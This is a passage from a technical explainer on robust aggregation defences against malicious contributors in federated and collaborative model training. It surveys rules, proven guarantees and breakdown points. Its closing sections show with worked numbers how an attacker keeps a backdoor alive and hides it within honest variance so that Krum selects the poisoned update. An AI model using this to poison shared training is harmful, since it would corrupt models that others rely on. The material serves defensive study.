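$$v_{new} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-v)\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i-v\rVert}\right)$$

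The server computes the difference between each update and $v$, shortens any difference longer than the radius $\tau$, and moves $v$ by the average of all the resulting differences, so no update is discarded.

Suppose the previous result was 1.0 and $\tau=0.2$. The honest differences are −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the attacker's is cut to 0.2 whether they send 10 or 1.25. The five differences average 0.08, so the result is 1.08 in both cases.

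That depends on a good starting point and a good radius. If the server starts from 0, all five differences are cut to 0.2 and the result is only 0.2, so it would need several more steps. If it starts from 1.0 with a radius of 1, the attacker who sends 10 raises the result to 1.24. Karimireddy and colleagues tried radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 on an image task and reported little difference in accuracy. But a radius of 1,000 probably clipped almost nothing, which suggests that the attacks in that test didn't rely on very large updates.

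*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) equates the rule with the Huber estimator, an older tool from statistics. The estimator treats points within a distance $\tau$ of its estimate as the mean does and points farther away as the geometric median does. If the server repeats the step in the example until the result stops changing, it gets 1.1 against the crude attacker, like the median, and 1.09 against the careful one, like the mean.

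The computation per step grows only linearly with $n$, because the server compares each update with $v$ rather than with every other update. Karimireddy and colleagues describe the rule as compatible with secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that lets the server see the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. Contributors would then have to clip their own updates, and someone would still have to make sure that dishonest contributors do so.

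They pair the rule with worker momentum, in which each contributor sends a running average of its past gradients (the corrections its own data call for) in place of the latest one:

$$m_i^{t} = (1-\beta)\,g_i^{t}+\beta\, m_i^{t-1}$$

Here $g_i^t$ is contributor $i$'s gradient in round $t$, and $\beta$ is a number below 1 that determines how slowly the average changes. Momentum helps against an attacker who pushes gently in the same direction every round. Honest contributors' random errors largely cancel over time, but a steady push doesn't. The honest messages therefore draw closer together, which makes the push easier to detect. Momentum works less well when honest contributors differ in lasting ways, because those differences don't cancel.

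### When honest contributors differ

Lasting differences between honest contributors can make these rules fail even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues call the median, the geometric median, Krum and Bulyan "middle-seekers", and give a simple case in which they fail. An odd number of honest contributors each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true average is 0, but the median and Krum must return +1 or −1, however many contributors there are.

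A more realistic test, with no attackers, used pictures of handwritten digits. Half the pictures showed one digit, a quarter showed a second, and the other digits were increasingly rare. The median, the geometric median and Krum all stopped at about 75% accuracy because they had learned only the two most common digits. Centered clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this limit. Each of the 16 machines computed its update from one picture at a time, which makes the updates unusually dissimilar, so the effect would normally be milder. Still, a community project could lose the work of its only contributor in a rare language in the same way.

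Two preparatory steps are meant to make the updates more alike before aggregation. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proposed the simpler one in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of $s$, averages each bucket and applies a rule such as the median to those averages. Each average mixes several contributors' data, so it's usually nearer the overall mean than a single update is. Bucketing adds negligible overhead.

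But one attacker distorts the average of its whole bucket. With buckets of two, the five values might fall into (0.9, 1.2), (1.0, 10) and (1.1), with averages of 1.05, 5.5 and 1.1. The median is 1.1, but the attacker now controls one input in three instead of one in five. The median also depends on the shuffle, and other arrangements of the same five values give medians from 1.0 to 1.2. Allouah and colleagues note that in the worst case bucketing multiplies the attackers' share by $s$, so $s$ can't safely exceed $n/2f$. An attacker who takes part in many rounds can expect a favorable shuffle in some of them.

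Their own alternative, nearest neighbour mixing (NNM), involves no shuffling. The server replaces every update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, counting itself:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f}u_{i:j}$$

where $u_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th closest update to $u_i$. It then applies an ordinary rule to $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Finding the neighbours takes about as much work as Krum.

When the attacker sends 10, the four updates nearest to each honest value are the four honest values, so the honest values all become 1.05, and the attacker's becomes 3.33. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum then all return exactly 1.05.

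Some of the averages include the careful attacker's update. After mixing, 0.9 and 1.0 become 1.05, while 1.1, 1.2 and 1.25 all become 1.14. Krum now returns 1.14, which is better than the 1.2 it gave without mixing, but the median also returns 1.14, which is worse than its earlier 1.1. Allouah and colleagues proved that when attackers are few, mixing shrinks the spread of the honest updates in every round, whereas bucketing does so only on average. This doesn't mean that mixing helps every rule against every attack.

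### Filters built for backdoors

The rules so far limit damage of any kind. Another group of defences tries to identify contributors who are planting a backdoor and average only the rest. Most of these filters rely more on an update's direction than its length. They compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for two at a right angle and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues explain in *FedGraph* that an honest update's length varies with the size of the contributor's dataset and the training settings, so length reveals less than direction about what the contributor was training for.

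FLAME has three stages. First, the server computes the cosine similarity between every two submissions and uses a clustering algorithm to group similar ones. It keeps the main group, which must contain more than half the contributors, and drops the outliers. Second, it shortens every remaining update that is longer than the median length down to that length. This limit adapts to each round, so it doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Finally, the server averages the updates and adds a little random noise, which is meant to blur whatever remains of a backdoor.

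A single number's only direction is its sign, so FLAME's first stage does nothing in the five-value example. The clipping stage lowers every value above 1.1 to 1.1. The average before noise is then 1.04 for both attackers, which is very close to 1.05, though partly by luck.

FreqFed also clusters the submissions and keeps the largest group, but it first applies the discrete cosine transform, which image compression also uses. This rewrites each update as a sum of low-frequency and high-frequency waves. The server compares contributors using only the low-frequency waves, which carry most of an update's overall pattern, so it has much less data to compare. The meaning of a low-frequency wave is less clear here than in a photograph, because the order of the units in a neural network's layer is arbitrary.

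AlignIns gives every update two scores. The first is the update's cosine similarity to the current shared model. For the second, the server records whether most contributors want to raise or lower each weight, then counts how often a given contributor agrees with the majority on the weights that contributor changes most. This second score is meant to catch a backdoor that depends on a few large changes and barely affects the update's overall direction. The server drops any update with either score too many standard deviations from the median, clips the remaining updates to their median length, and averages them.

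FedGraph, which Chen and colleagues designed for language models, reverses Krum's approach by treating similarity between updates as a warning sign. Honest contributors have different data, so their updates are scattered, while several attackers working on the same backdoor produce similar updates. The server builds a network by linking any two contributors whose updates have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.8. For each contributor, it measures the number of links, how often the contributor lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else. The server then clusters contributors by these measures and gives the outliers a weight of zero.

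In the five-value example, Krum chose 1.2 because the attacker's value was close to it, whereas FedGraph would treat very close values as a warning sign. This method needs at least two attackers to work as intended, because a lone attacker's update has no other malicious update to resemble. It could also mistake two honest contributors with nearly identical datasets for colluding attackers.

### A small trusted dataset

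FLTrust avoids the question of which contributors form the majority. The server operator collects a small dataset that they trust, perhaps a hundred examples, and in each round trains on it to produce an update $u_0$ of their own. Every contributor then gets a trust score:

$$T_i = \max\left(0,\ \cos(u_i,u_0)\right)$$

An update at a right angle to the server's, or pointing the other way, scores 0 and has no effect. One at 60 degrees scores one half. The server rescales all the updates to the length of its own and takes their average, weighted by trust:

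$$\frac{1}{\sum_{j}T_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n}T_i\,\frac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\,u_i$$

If the server's own update in the five-value example is 1.0, all five contributors' updates point in the same direction as the server's and score 1. Rescaling turns each value into 1.0, so the attacker gains nothing by sending 10 or 1.25. The honest contributors also lose any influence over the size of the change.

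In principle, FLTrust can work even when most contributors are attackers, because it compares each update with one computed from trusted data rather than with other contributors' updates. Its weakness is that the trusted data may not cover what contributors are teaching the model. A hundred English examples, for instance, are a poor basis for judging whether an update that teaches Welsh is malicious. An attacker can also keep some influence by submitting an update that points partly in the trusted direction and partly towards a backdoor.

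### What each rule assumes

In the table below, the rules marked "no" under "Known $f$" still need at least an honest majority, except for FLTrust.

| Rule | Known $f$ | View of every update | Similar honest data | Trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less than the median | No |
| Geometric median | No | Yes | Yes | No |
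| Krum, Multi-Krum | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bulyan | Yes, with $n\ge 4f+3$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Centered clipping | No, but needs a radius | Not if contributors can be made to clip | Mostly within the radius | No |
| Bucketing, before another rule | Yes, to limit the bucket size | Yes | Less than the rule alone | No |
| NNM, before another rule | Yes | Yes | Less than the rule alone | No |
| FLAME, FreqFed | No | Yes | Most honest updates must form one group | No |
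| AlignIns | No, but needs thresholds | Yes | Most honest updates must score alike | No |
| FLTrust | No | Yes | Honest updates must resemble the trusted one | Yes |

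## What the theorems guarantee, and for how many attackers

A typical theorem about a robust aggregation rule shows that training still ends near a good model for the honest contributors, as long as at most $f$ of the $n$ contributors are Byzantine and the honest contributors' data don't differ too much. The distance from that model depends on the rule, the share of attackers and how much the honest data differ. The guarantees are weak for small groups, and if the honest data differ a lot, they can no longer hold even when attackers make up well under half the group.

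### What counts as success

Let $\mathcal{L}_i(w)$ be the loss on contributor $i$'s data, which measures how badly a model with weights $w$ does there. If $H$ is the set of honest contributors, their average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_H(w) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\mathcal{L}_i(w)$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(w)$ describes how this average changes as the weights change, and it is zero at a minimum. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues call a learning algorithm $(f,\varepsilon)$-Byzantine resilient if, despite $f$ Byzantine contributors, it outputs a model $\hat{w}$ with

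$$\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\hat{w})\rVert^2 \le \varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, no slight adjustment of the weights would reduce the honest contributors' average loss by much. That loss may still be high, because the gradient is also zero at some points that aren't minima. Theorists accept this weaker goal because finding the lowest loss of a neural network is intractable in general. The definition also covers only the honest contributors' own data, which might not contain a backdoor's trigger.

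### The robustness coefficient

For a single round, what matters is how close the aggregation rule gets to the honest average. Allouah and colleagues call a rule $R$ $(f,\kappa)$-robust, for $f<n/2$, if every list of vectors $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and every group $S$ of $n-f$ of them satisfy

$$\lVert R(u_1,\dots,u_n)-\bar{u}_S\rVert^2 \le \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert u_i-\bar{u}_S\rVert^2$$

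where $\bar{u}_S$ is the group's average. The right-hand side is the group's variance multiplied by the robustness coefficient $\kappa$. The inequality has to hold for every group of that size because the server doesn't know which group is the honest one.

In the earlier example with honest values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the variance is 0.0125. The median returned 1.1, so its squared error was 0.0025, or 0.2 times the variance. When the attacker sent 1.25, Krum returned 1.2, with a squared error of 1.8 times the variance. A valid $\kappa$ has to hold for all possible inputs, so it is usually much larger than the ratio in any one example. Plain averaging has no valid $\kappa$, since an attacker can make its error as large as they like.

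No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. To see why, suppose eight of ten contributors send 0, two send 1, and $f=2$. The eight zeros might be the honest group, with a variance of zero, so the rule must return 0. But the honest group might be the two ones and six of the zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The squared error is then 0.0625, a third of the variance, and $f/(n-2f)$ is also a third.

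The same argument shows why $f$ must stay below $n/2$. If five contributors send 0, five send 1 and $f=5$, either group could be the honest one, so the rule would have to return both 0 and 1.

The table gives the coefficients that Allouah and colleagues proved, with $n=10$. Their main comparison leaves out the constant factors, which they give in an appendix.

| Rule | $\kappa$ without its constant | $f=2$ | $f=4$ | Constant | $f=2$ with constant | $f=4$ with constant |
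|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | $\frac{f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 0.44 | 6 | 6 | 2.67 | 36 |
| Krum | $1+\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 1.33 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| Geometric median | $\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 1.78 | 9 | 4 | 7.11 | 36 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 1.78 | 9 | 4 | 7.11 | 36 |
| Lower bound for any rule | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.33 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 2 |

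Including the constants changes the ranking. At $f=2$, Krum drops from above the two medians to below them, and at $f=4$ the trimmed mean drops from above the medians to a tie with them.

Even the figures with constants are only upper limits on each rule's true coefficient. Bareilles and colleagues define the true coefficient, $\kappa^*$, as the smallest value for which the inequality always holds, and they show that the earlier limit for Krum was too high. By their formulas, for $n=10$ and $f=2$, Krum's $\kappa^*$ is between 1 and 7.8, and Multi-Krum's is between 1.3 and 4.4 when it averages eight updates. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which rule is more robust in a group of ten.

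The table is more useful for broad patterns. Every coefficient rises steeply as $f$ approaches $n/2$. When attackers are a tiny minority, the trimmed mean's coefficient falls towards zero, but those of Krum and the medians do not. Gaucher and colleagues give a newer figure of $2f/(n-3f)$ for the Huber estimator, which is centered clipping repeated until the result stops changing. With two attackers among ten contributors, this figure is 1, lower than any limit in the table, but the formula gives no guarantee once a third of contributors are Byzantine.

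For the coordinate-wise rules, the inequality also holds for each weight separately. If honest values in the rank-16 adapter from the Bulyan example typically lie 0.01 from their mean, then with two attackers among ten, the trimmed mean can differ from the honest mean by at most about 0.016 in any one weight. Krum's guarantee only limits the total distance from the honest mean, which can be up to about 10.

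### From one round to a trained model

To get from one round to a whole training run, the proofs also need a limit on how much honest contributors differ. The usual measure of this heterogeneity is $G^2$, a number such that for every possible model $w$

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(w)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(w)\rVert^2 \le G^2$$

In *Fixing by Mixing* the training procedure is gradient descent with a robust rule in place of the average. In each of $T$ rounds, every honest contributor sends the gradient for all of its data, and the server combines what it receives and takes a step. At the end, the server keeps the model from the round with the smallest combined gradient. Allouah and colleagues proved that this model satisfies

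$$\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\hat{w})\rVert^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\left(\mathcal{L}_H(w^0)-\mathcal{L}^*\right)}{T}$$

$w^0$ is the starting model, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible value of the honest loss, and the constant $L$ limits how quickly gradients change as the weights move. Doubling the number of rounds halves the second term but does not change $4\kappa G^2$, which is zero only if all honest contributors have the same gradients.

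For the trimmed mean with two attackers among ten, $4\kappa G^2$ equals $10.7G^2$. If honest gradients typically differ from their average by a distance of 1, the final average gradient could have a length of up to 3.3. This guarantee is loose because an honest gradient of that length would normally mean the model still has a lot to learn.

The theorem also assumes a more regular process than most community projects follow, with each contributor sending one gradient per round. In practice, contributors often train for many steps before sending anything. A merge of finished models has only one round, so only the robustness inequality itself applies.

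### Why differing data give an attacker cover

No rule can avoid the error that depends on $G^2$. Suppose again that two of ten contributors may be Byzantine. Each contributor's data favour some value for a single weight, and the loss is half the squared distance from that value. Eight contributors behave as if their data favour 0, and two as if theirs favour 1. If the two are attackers, the right answer is 0. But if they are the only honest contributors with data in a rare language, and two of the other eight are attackers, the right answer is 0.25.

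The server receives the same messages in both cases in every round, so more training doesn't help it distinguish them. Its best choice is 0.125, halfway between the two answers. The gradient of the honest loss then has length 0.125 in either case, and the square of that length is one twelfth of the honest variance of 0.1875.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved a general version. In its simplest form, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient smaller than

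$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2$$

which gives one twelfth of $G^2$ in this example. When attackers are few, the bound grows in proportion to $(f/n)G^2$. The error in the convergence theorem grows at the same rate if the rule's $\kappa$ is proportional to $f/n$, and theorists then call the rule optimal. But this concerns only the rate of growth. With two attackers among ten, the trimmed mean's guarantee of $10.7\,G^2$ is 128 times the lower bound.

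### What nearest neighbour mixing adds

Of the rules in the table, only the trimmed mean has a $\kappa$ of the optimal order. Nearest neighbour mixing (NNM), which averages each update with its closest neighbours before the main rule runs, brings the others to the same order. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues proved that if a rule has coefficient $\kappa$, then mixing followed by that rule has a coefficient of at most

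$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$$

With one attacker among 1,000 contributors, the limit for the median falls from 4.0 to 0.04. The convergence error then becomes proportional to $(f/n)G^2$, which matches the scaling of the lower bound.

But in a small group, the formula can give a worse limit with mixing than without. For the median with two attackers among ten, the limit rises from 7.1 to 16.2. Mixing improves the limit only when attackers make up less than about 9% of contributors.

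The experiments in *Fixing by Mixing* were much more favourable. Allouah and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits with 17 contributors, four of them Byzantine, and gave the honest ones very different proportions of each digit. They tried five attacks on each rule. Mixing raised the median's worst-case accuracy from 19% to 75% and Krum's from 10% to 70%. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98%. According to the formula, mixing should have made the median worse in this setting, taking it from 8.3 to 23.

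The trimmed mean also improved, from 27% to 79%, even though its coefficient was already of the optimal order. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis could explain this, although their worst-case analysis can't. A maintainer choosing a rule for a group of this size should probably rely more on the experiments than on the coefficients.

### When fewer than half is already too many

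The requirement that one $G^2$ should hold for every possible model is often unrealistic. *Robust Distributed Learning* gives a small example in which two honest contributors fit a single weight $w$, one with gradient $w$ and the other with gradient 0. Their variance is $w^2/4$, which has no upper limit as $w$ grows. The paper therefore uses a looser condition, in which honest contributors may differ more where their average gradient is large:

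$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(w)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(w)\rVert^2 \le G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(w)\rVert^2$$

$B$ limits how fast the differences can grow. In the example, the average gradient is $w/2$, so the condition holds with $G=0$ and $B=1$.

Under this condition, Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can give a guarantee unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

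The right-hand side is the breakdown point. It is one half only if $B=0$.

| $B$ | Breakdown point | Most attackers among 10 | Most attackers among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 4 | 49 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 33 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1 | 16 |
| 3 | 1/11 | 0 | 9 |

The proof again uses two cases that the server can't tell apart. Most contributors have losses that barely change with the weight. A few honest contributors have losses that depend strongly on it and favour one value, and an equal number of attackers pretend that theirs favour a different value just as strongly. The majority's losses don't show which group is honest. Once the number of attackers reaches the breakdown point, the two values can be arbitrarily far apart without violating the condition. Something similar could happen in a fine-tuning project if only a few members have data on a specialised subject.

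In a test on handwritten digits, each of ten honest contributors had pictures of a single digit, and the researchers added between one and nine attackers. They combined NNM with the trimmed mean, Krum and the two medians in turn. All four combinations failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the group, which is the breakdown point for $B^2=2$. The researchers had to approximate $G$ and $B$ because exact values are hard to find for a real task, so a project can't normally work out its exact breakdown point.

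Actual rules may also lose their guarantee before the breakdown point. The matching convergence theorem requires $\kappa B^2<1$ and leaves an error of $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$. With one attacker among ten, guarantees are possible in principle for any $B^2$ below 8. For the trimmed mean, the proven $\kappa$ is 0.84, so the theorem applies only when $B^2$ is below 1.2. The newer coefficient from Gaucher and colleagues raises this limit to 3.5. The factor $1-\kappa B^2$ also slows training, and Allouah and colleagues left open whether that is unavoidable.

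### Small pushes over many rounds

The theorems so far assume that contributors compute exact gradients from all their data. In practice, contributors use a few randomly chosen examples at a time, which adds noise. An attacker can hide a small, steady push in that noise. If an honest contributor's random error is typically 1 in size, its errors over 100 rounds add up to about 10, while a push of 0.5 in the same direction every round adds up to 50.

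A memoryless rule, which looks only at the current round, can't make use of this difference. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any such rule there are problems on which the excess loss never falls below roughly

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the loss. This holds even if all contributors draw their examples from the same source. Formally, the proof needs a number of attackers that grows slowly with the number of rounds, and for 1,000 rounds it takes about 32. A ten-person project is outside the theorem, though the same kind of attack could still work there.

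Worker momentum, the running average described earlier, gives the server information from past steps as well as the current one. With $\beta=0.9$, averaging shrinks independent noise of size 1 to about 0.23 but leaves a steady push of 0.5 unchanged, so the push goes from half the size of the noise to about twice its size.

With momentum, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient falls roughly as

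$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{f}{n}\right)}$$

This goes to zero, so with identically distributed data the attackers can slow convergence but not prevent it. They still remove most of the benefit of a larger group. If 10% of contributors are Byzantine, going from 10 contributors to 1,000 reduces the error by only about 30%, compared with 90% without attackers.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, worked out what happens when there is both noise and heterogeneity. Ignoring constants, the errors that remain after any amount of training are

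$$\frac{\kappa(\sigma^2+G^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}\ \text{ without momentum,}\qquad \frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}\ \text{ with momentum.}$$

If $\kappa=0.5$, $B=1$, $G^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=4$, momentum reduces the remaining error from 5 to 1. Both procedures have matching lower bounds, so a better analysis of momentum wouldn't remove the part of the error due to $G^2$.

Momentum relies on the same contributors being Byzantine throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if the attackers can change in every round, their lower bound applies to all algorithms, and they suggest registering participants in advance. This matters for volunteer projects, where people come and go and an attacker can return under a new account. A contributor who turns honest also continues to do harm for a while, because their running average still contains their earlier malicious updates.

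*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) allows the set of attackers to change a limited number of times. Contributors send gradients computed from batches of several randomly chosen sizes, and the server combines these to cancel most of the attackers' bias. This method relies on far less history than momentum does. Training converges almost as fast as with fixed attackers if the attackers change in no more than about $\sqrt{T}$ of $T$ rounds, or 100 out of 10,000. The proof assumes that everyone draws on the same data and that the gradient noise never exceeds a fixed size.

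### Faster training and weaker assumptions

Work from 2026 extends the guarantees to training methods closer to the ones people use in practice. Gaucher and colleagues treat the output of a robust rule as an ordinary gradient with a limited error, which lets them apply theorems from general optimisation. One result covers accelerated methods, which need fewer rounds. For a loss whose curvature lies between $\mu$ and $L$, the number of rounds is proportional to $L/\mu$ for ordinary gradient descent and to $\sqrt{L/\mu}$ for an accelerated method. If $L/\mu=100$, acceleration cuts the number of rounds tenfold.

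The accelerated method ends with an error of the same order as the slower one but tolerates fewer attackers. In the worst case, ignoring constants, the tolerable share of attackers for $L/\mu=100$ drops from 1% to 0.1%. Earlier accelerated methods that allowed for this kind of error tolerated 0.01% or less. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, but a language model's loss isn't strongly convex.

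Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, relax a different assumption. The constant $L$ in the older theorems has to hold everywhere, but in deep learning the gradient often changes faster where it is steeper. Even the simple function $w^4$ has no fixed $L$. Their condition lets the limit grow with the gradient:

$$\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(x)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(y)\rVert \le \left(L_0+L_1\sup_{u\in[x,y]}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(u)\rVert\right)\lVert x-y\rVert$$

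The server uses a robust rule to combine the contributors' momentum, then moves the model a preset distance in the resulting direction, so a sudden steep slope can't move it too far. After $K$ rounds, the length of the gradient is at most of order $K^{-1/4}$ plus a remainder of $4\kappa G$. The first term shrinks as fast as in the usual theorem for noisy gradients, which gives $T^{-1/2}$ for the squared length. The $\kappa$ here is defined with unsquared distances, so it isn't comparable with the values in the table above.

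In November, *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) extended this line of work to Muon, an optimiser that rescales the momentum of a whole weight matrix at once. Its guarantees cover non-convex losses but use a different measure of heterogeneity.

All these results still leave an error that depends on how much honest contributors differ. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) partly avoids this error by having contributors train a shared representation while each keeps a separate final layer for its own data. As training succeeds, the honest gradients for the shared part become more alike, so malicious gradients become harder to disguise. The proof assumes that attackers are in the minority and that the rule's $\kappa$ is of the optimal order.

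### A guarantee for fine-tuning language models

Egger and colleagues proved convergence for their zero-order method, in which contributors send a few numbers instead of a gradient or an adapter. Each number is the slope of the contributor's loss along a shared random direction $z$, measured a small distance $\rho$ to either side of the current model:

$$g_i = d\cdot\frac{\mathcal{L}_i(w+\rho z)-\mathcal{L}_i(w-\rho z)}{2\rho}$$

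where $d$ is the number of weights. The proof works because random directions roughly preserve the distances between the contributors' gradients. A rule that is robust for the full gradients therefore stays nearly as robust for the short lists of numbers.

The theorem covers non-convex losses and contributors with different data. It assumes that fewer than half of the contributors are Byzantine, that heterogeneity is bounded, and that the average loss meets an extra smoothness condition. Egger and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on three tasks, and report accuracy comparable to that of robust methods that send full gradients.

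Unlike the theorem for gradient descent, this one allows contributors to take several training steps before they report, as long as they use new random directions for each step. Reusing the same directions would let them send even fewer numbers, but only experiments support that version.

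## Why a convergence guarantee does not rule out a backdoor

A training run can satisfy a convergence theorem and still produce a model with a backdoor. The theorem bounds the gradient of the honest contributors' loss, which is averaged over their own examples, and these rarely contain the attacker's trigger. Many models perform equally well on those examples but respond differently to the trigger. The error that a robust aggregation rule allows in each round can be enough for an attacker to steer training towards a model with the backdoor.

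*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) notes that robust aggregation rules can limit how far attackers move the model's weights, but can't guarantee that the model's answer to a particular input stays the same.

### Two models with the same honest loss

Suppose a model has two weights and each input has two features. The feature $x_1$ is the right answer, either +1 or −1. The feature $x_2$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The model outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and its loss on an example is half the squared difference between this output and the right answer.

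| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | Right answer | Clean model, weights (1, 0) | Backdoored model, weights (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 | −3 |

If the honest data contain no triggers, only the first two rows count, and both models have zero loss and zero gradient. Both are perfect results by the definition of Byzantine resilience that Allouah and colleagues use. More rounds or more honest data of the same kind wouldn't help, because $x_2$ is always 0 in that data, so the gradient for the second weight is always 0.

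Suppose a share $q$ of the honest examples contain the trigger and have the right answers. The squared gradient of the backdoored model is then $4q^2$. If $q$ is one in a thousand, that is 0.000004, and a theorem excludes the backdoored model only if its limit on the squared gradient is lower. For the trimmed mean with two attackers among ten contributors, the part of the limit that more training can't remove was $10.7G^2$. This is below 0.000004 only if $G^2$ is less than 0.0000004, so the honest contributors' gradients would have to be almost identical.

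In this case, honest training pushes the second weight back towards zero, but slowly. With a step size of 1, each round removes a thousandth of the remaining backdoor, or 0.002 at first. An attacker who pushes the weight the other way by more than that in every round will keep the backdoor in place.

### Whether honest data contain the trigger

The attacker chooses the trigger, so they can pick something that nobody else's data are likely to contain. A random string of characters is an easy choice. *Attack of the Tails* instead uses natural but rare inputs, such as pictures of Southwest Airlines planes labeled "truck" or positive tweets about a particular film director labeled "negative". A model would normally label these inputs correctly.

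The researchers also gave honest contributors some of the rare inputs with correct labels. The attack weakened in all five tasks as the honest contributors' share of these inputs grew, but it was still fairly strong when they held half. Broad honest data therefore help against a trigger that occurs naturally, but not against a string that the attacker made up.

### Why a large network has room for a backdoor

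A backdoor is easy in the two-weight model because only the trigger uses one of the weights. Real networks don't separate their weights so cleanly. *Attack of the Tails* contains a theorem about when they can still hold a backdoor, which links backdoors to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong.

The theorem starts from a network for which adversarial versions of the rare inputs exist. It shows that changing the weights of a single layer can then produce the same wrong answers on the rare inputs themselves, without altering them, and leave the answers on the honest examples as they were. Let $h$ be what the layer receives for an example, $W$ the layer's weights, and $e$ the shift in $h$ that the adversarial alteration would cause. The change in the weights, $\Delta$, has to satisfy

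$$\Delta h = 0 \ \text{ for honest examples,}\qquad \Delta h = We \ \text{ for rare inputs.}$$

In the two-weight model, $\Delta$ is (0, −2), which adds nothing to the output for an honest input and −2 for a triggered one. For a network, these are linear equations, and they have a solution if the vectors $h$ for all the examples are linearly independent. The size of the smallest solution obeys

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

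where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the adversarial alteration, $m$ is the number of rare inputs, and $\rho$ is small if the layer represents some of the examples almost alike. The easier it is to fool the model with altered inputs, the smaller the change to the weights that a backdoor needs.

The independence condition is demanding because a layer that receives 4,096 numbers can have at most 4,096 linearly independent inputs. For such a layer, the theorem therefore covers at most 4,096 examples, including both honest and rare ones. The theorem also assumes a simple, fully connected network. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and people have planted backdoors in much larger networks trained on far more data. The theorem is more useful for its implication that, where it applies, a method that reliably prevented backdoors would also prevent adversarial examples. Preventing adversarial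 examples was a major open problem when the paper came out in 2020.

The paper also shows that checking whether a network agrees with a correct reference function on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method does it in reasonable time for all networks. It further shows that the differences between a network and its reference can be confined to a region so small that a search guided by gradients will almost certainly miss it. If a backdoor needed 40 particular yes-or-no features to be switched on together, about one random input in a trillion would trigger it. Both results describe worst cases, and an inspector might well find a particular backdoor without checking every input.

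### Hiding within the honest variance

An attacker still has to get the change past the aggregation rule. A robust rule's squared error can be up to $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates, and the guarantee doesn't restrict the direction of that error.

Suppose five contributors train the two-weight model. The four honest ones propose changing the first weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, as in the earlier example, and leaving the second alone. The attacker sends (1.05, −0.08). Krum again compares each update with its two nearest neighbours. The attacker's update scores 0.0178 and the best honest ones score 0.0189, so Krum picks the attacker's.

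For the first weight, this update equals the honest mean. Its squared error is 0.0064, about half the honest variance of 0.0125, so any guarantee with a $\kappa$ above roughly 0.5 permits it. Later in training the honest updates will centre on zero, but if they stay as spread out, the attacker can repeat the attack. After 25 rounds, the second weight has moved from 0 to −2.

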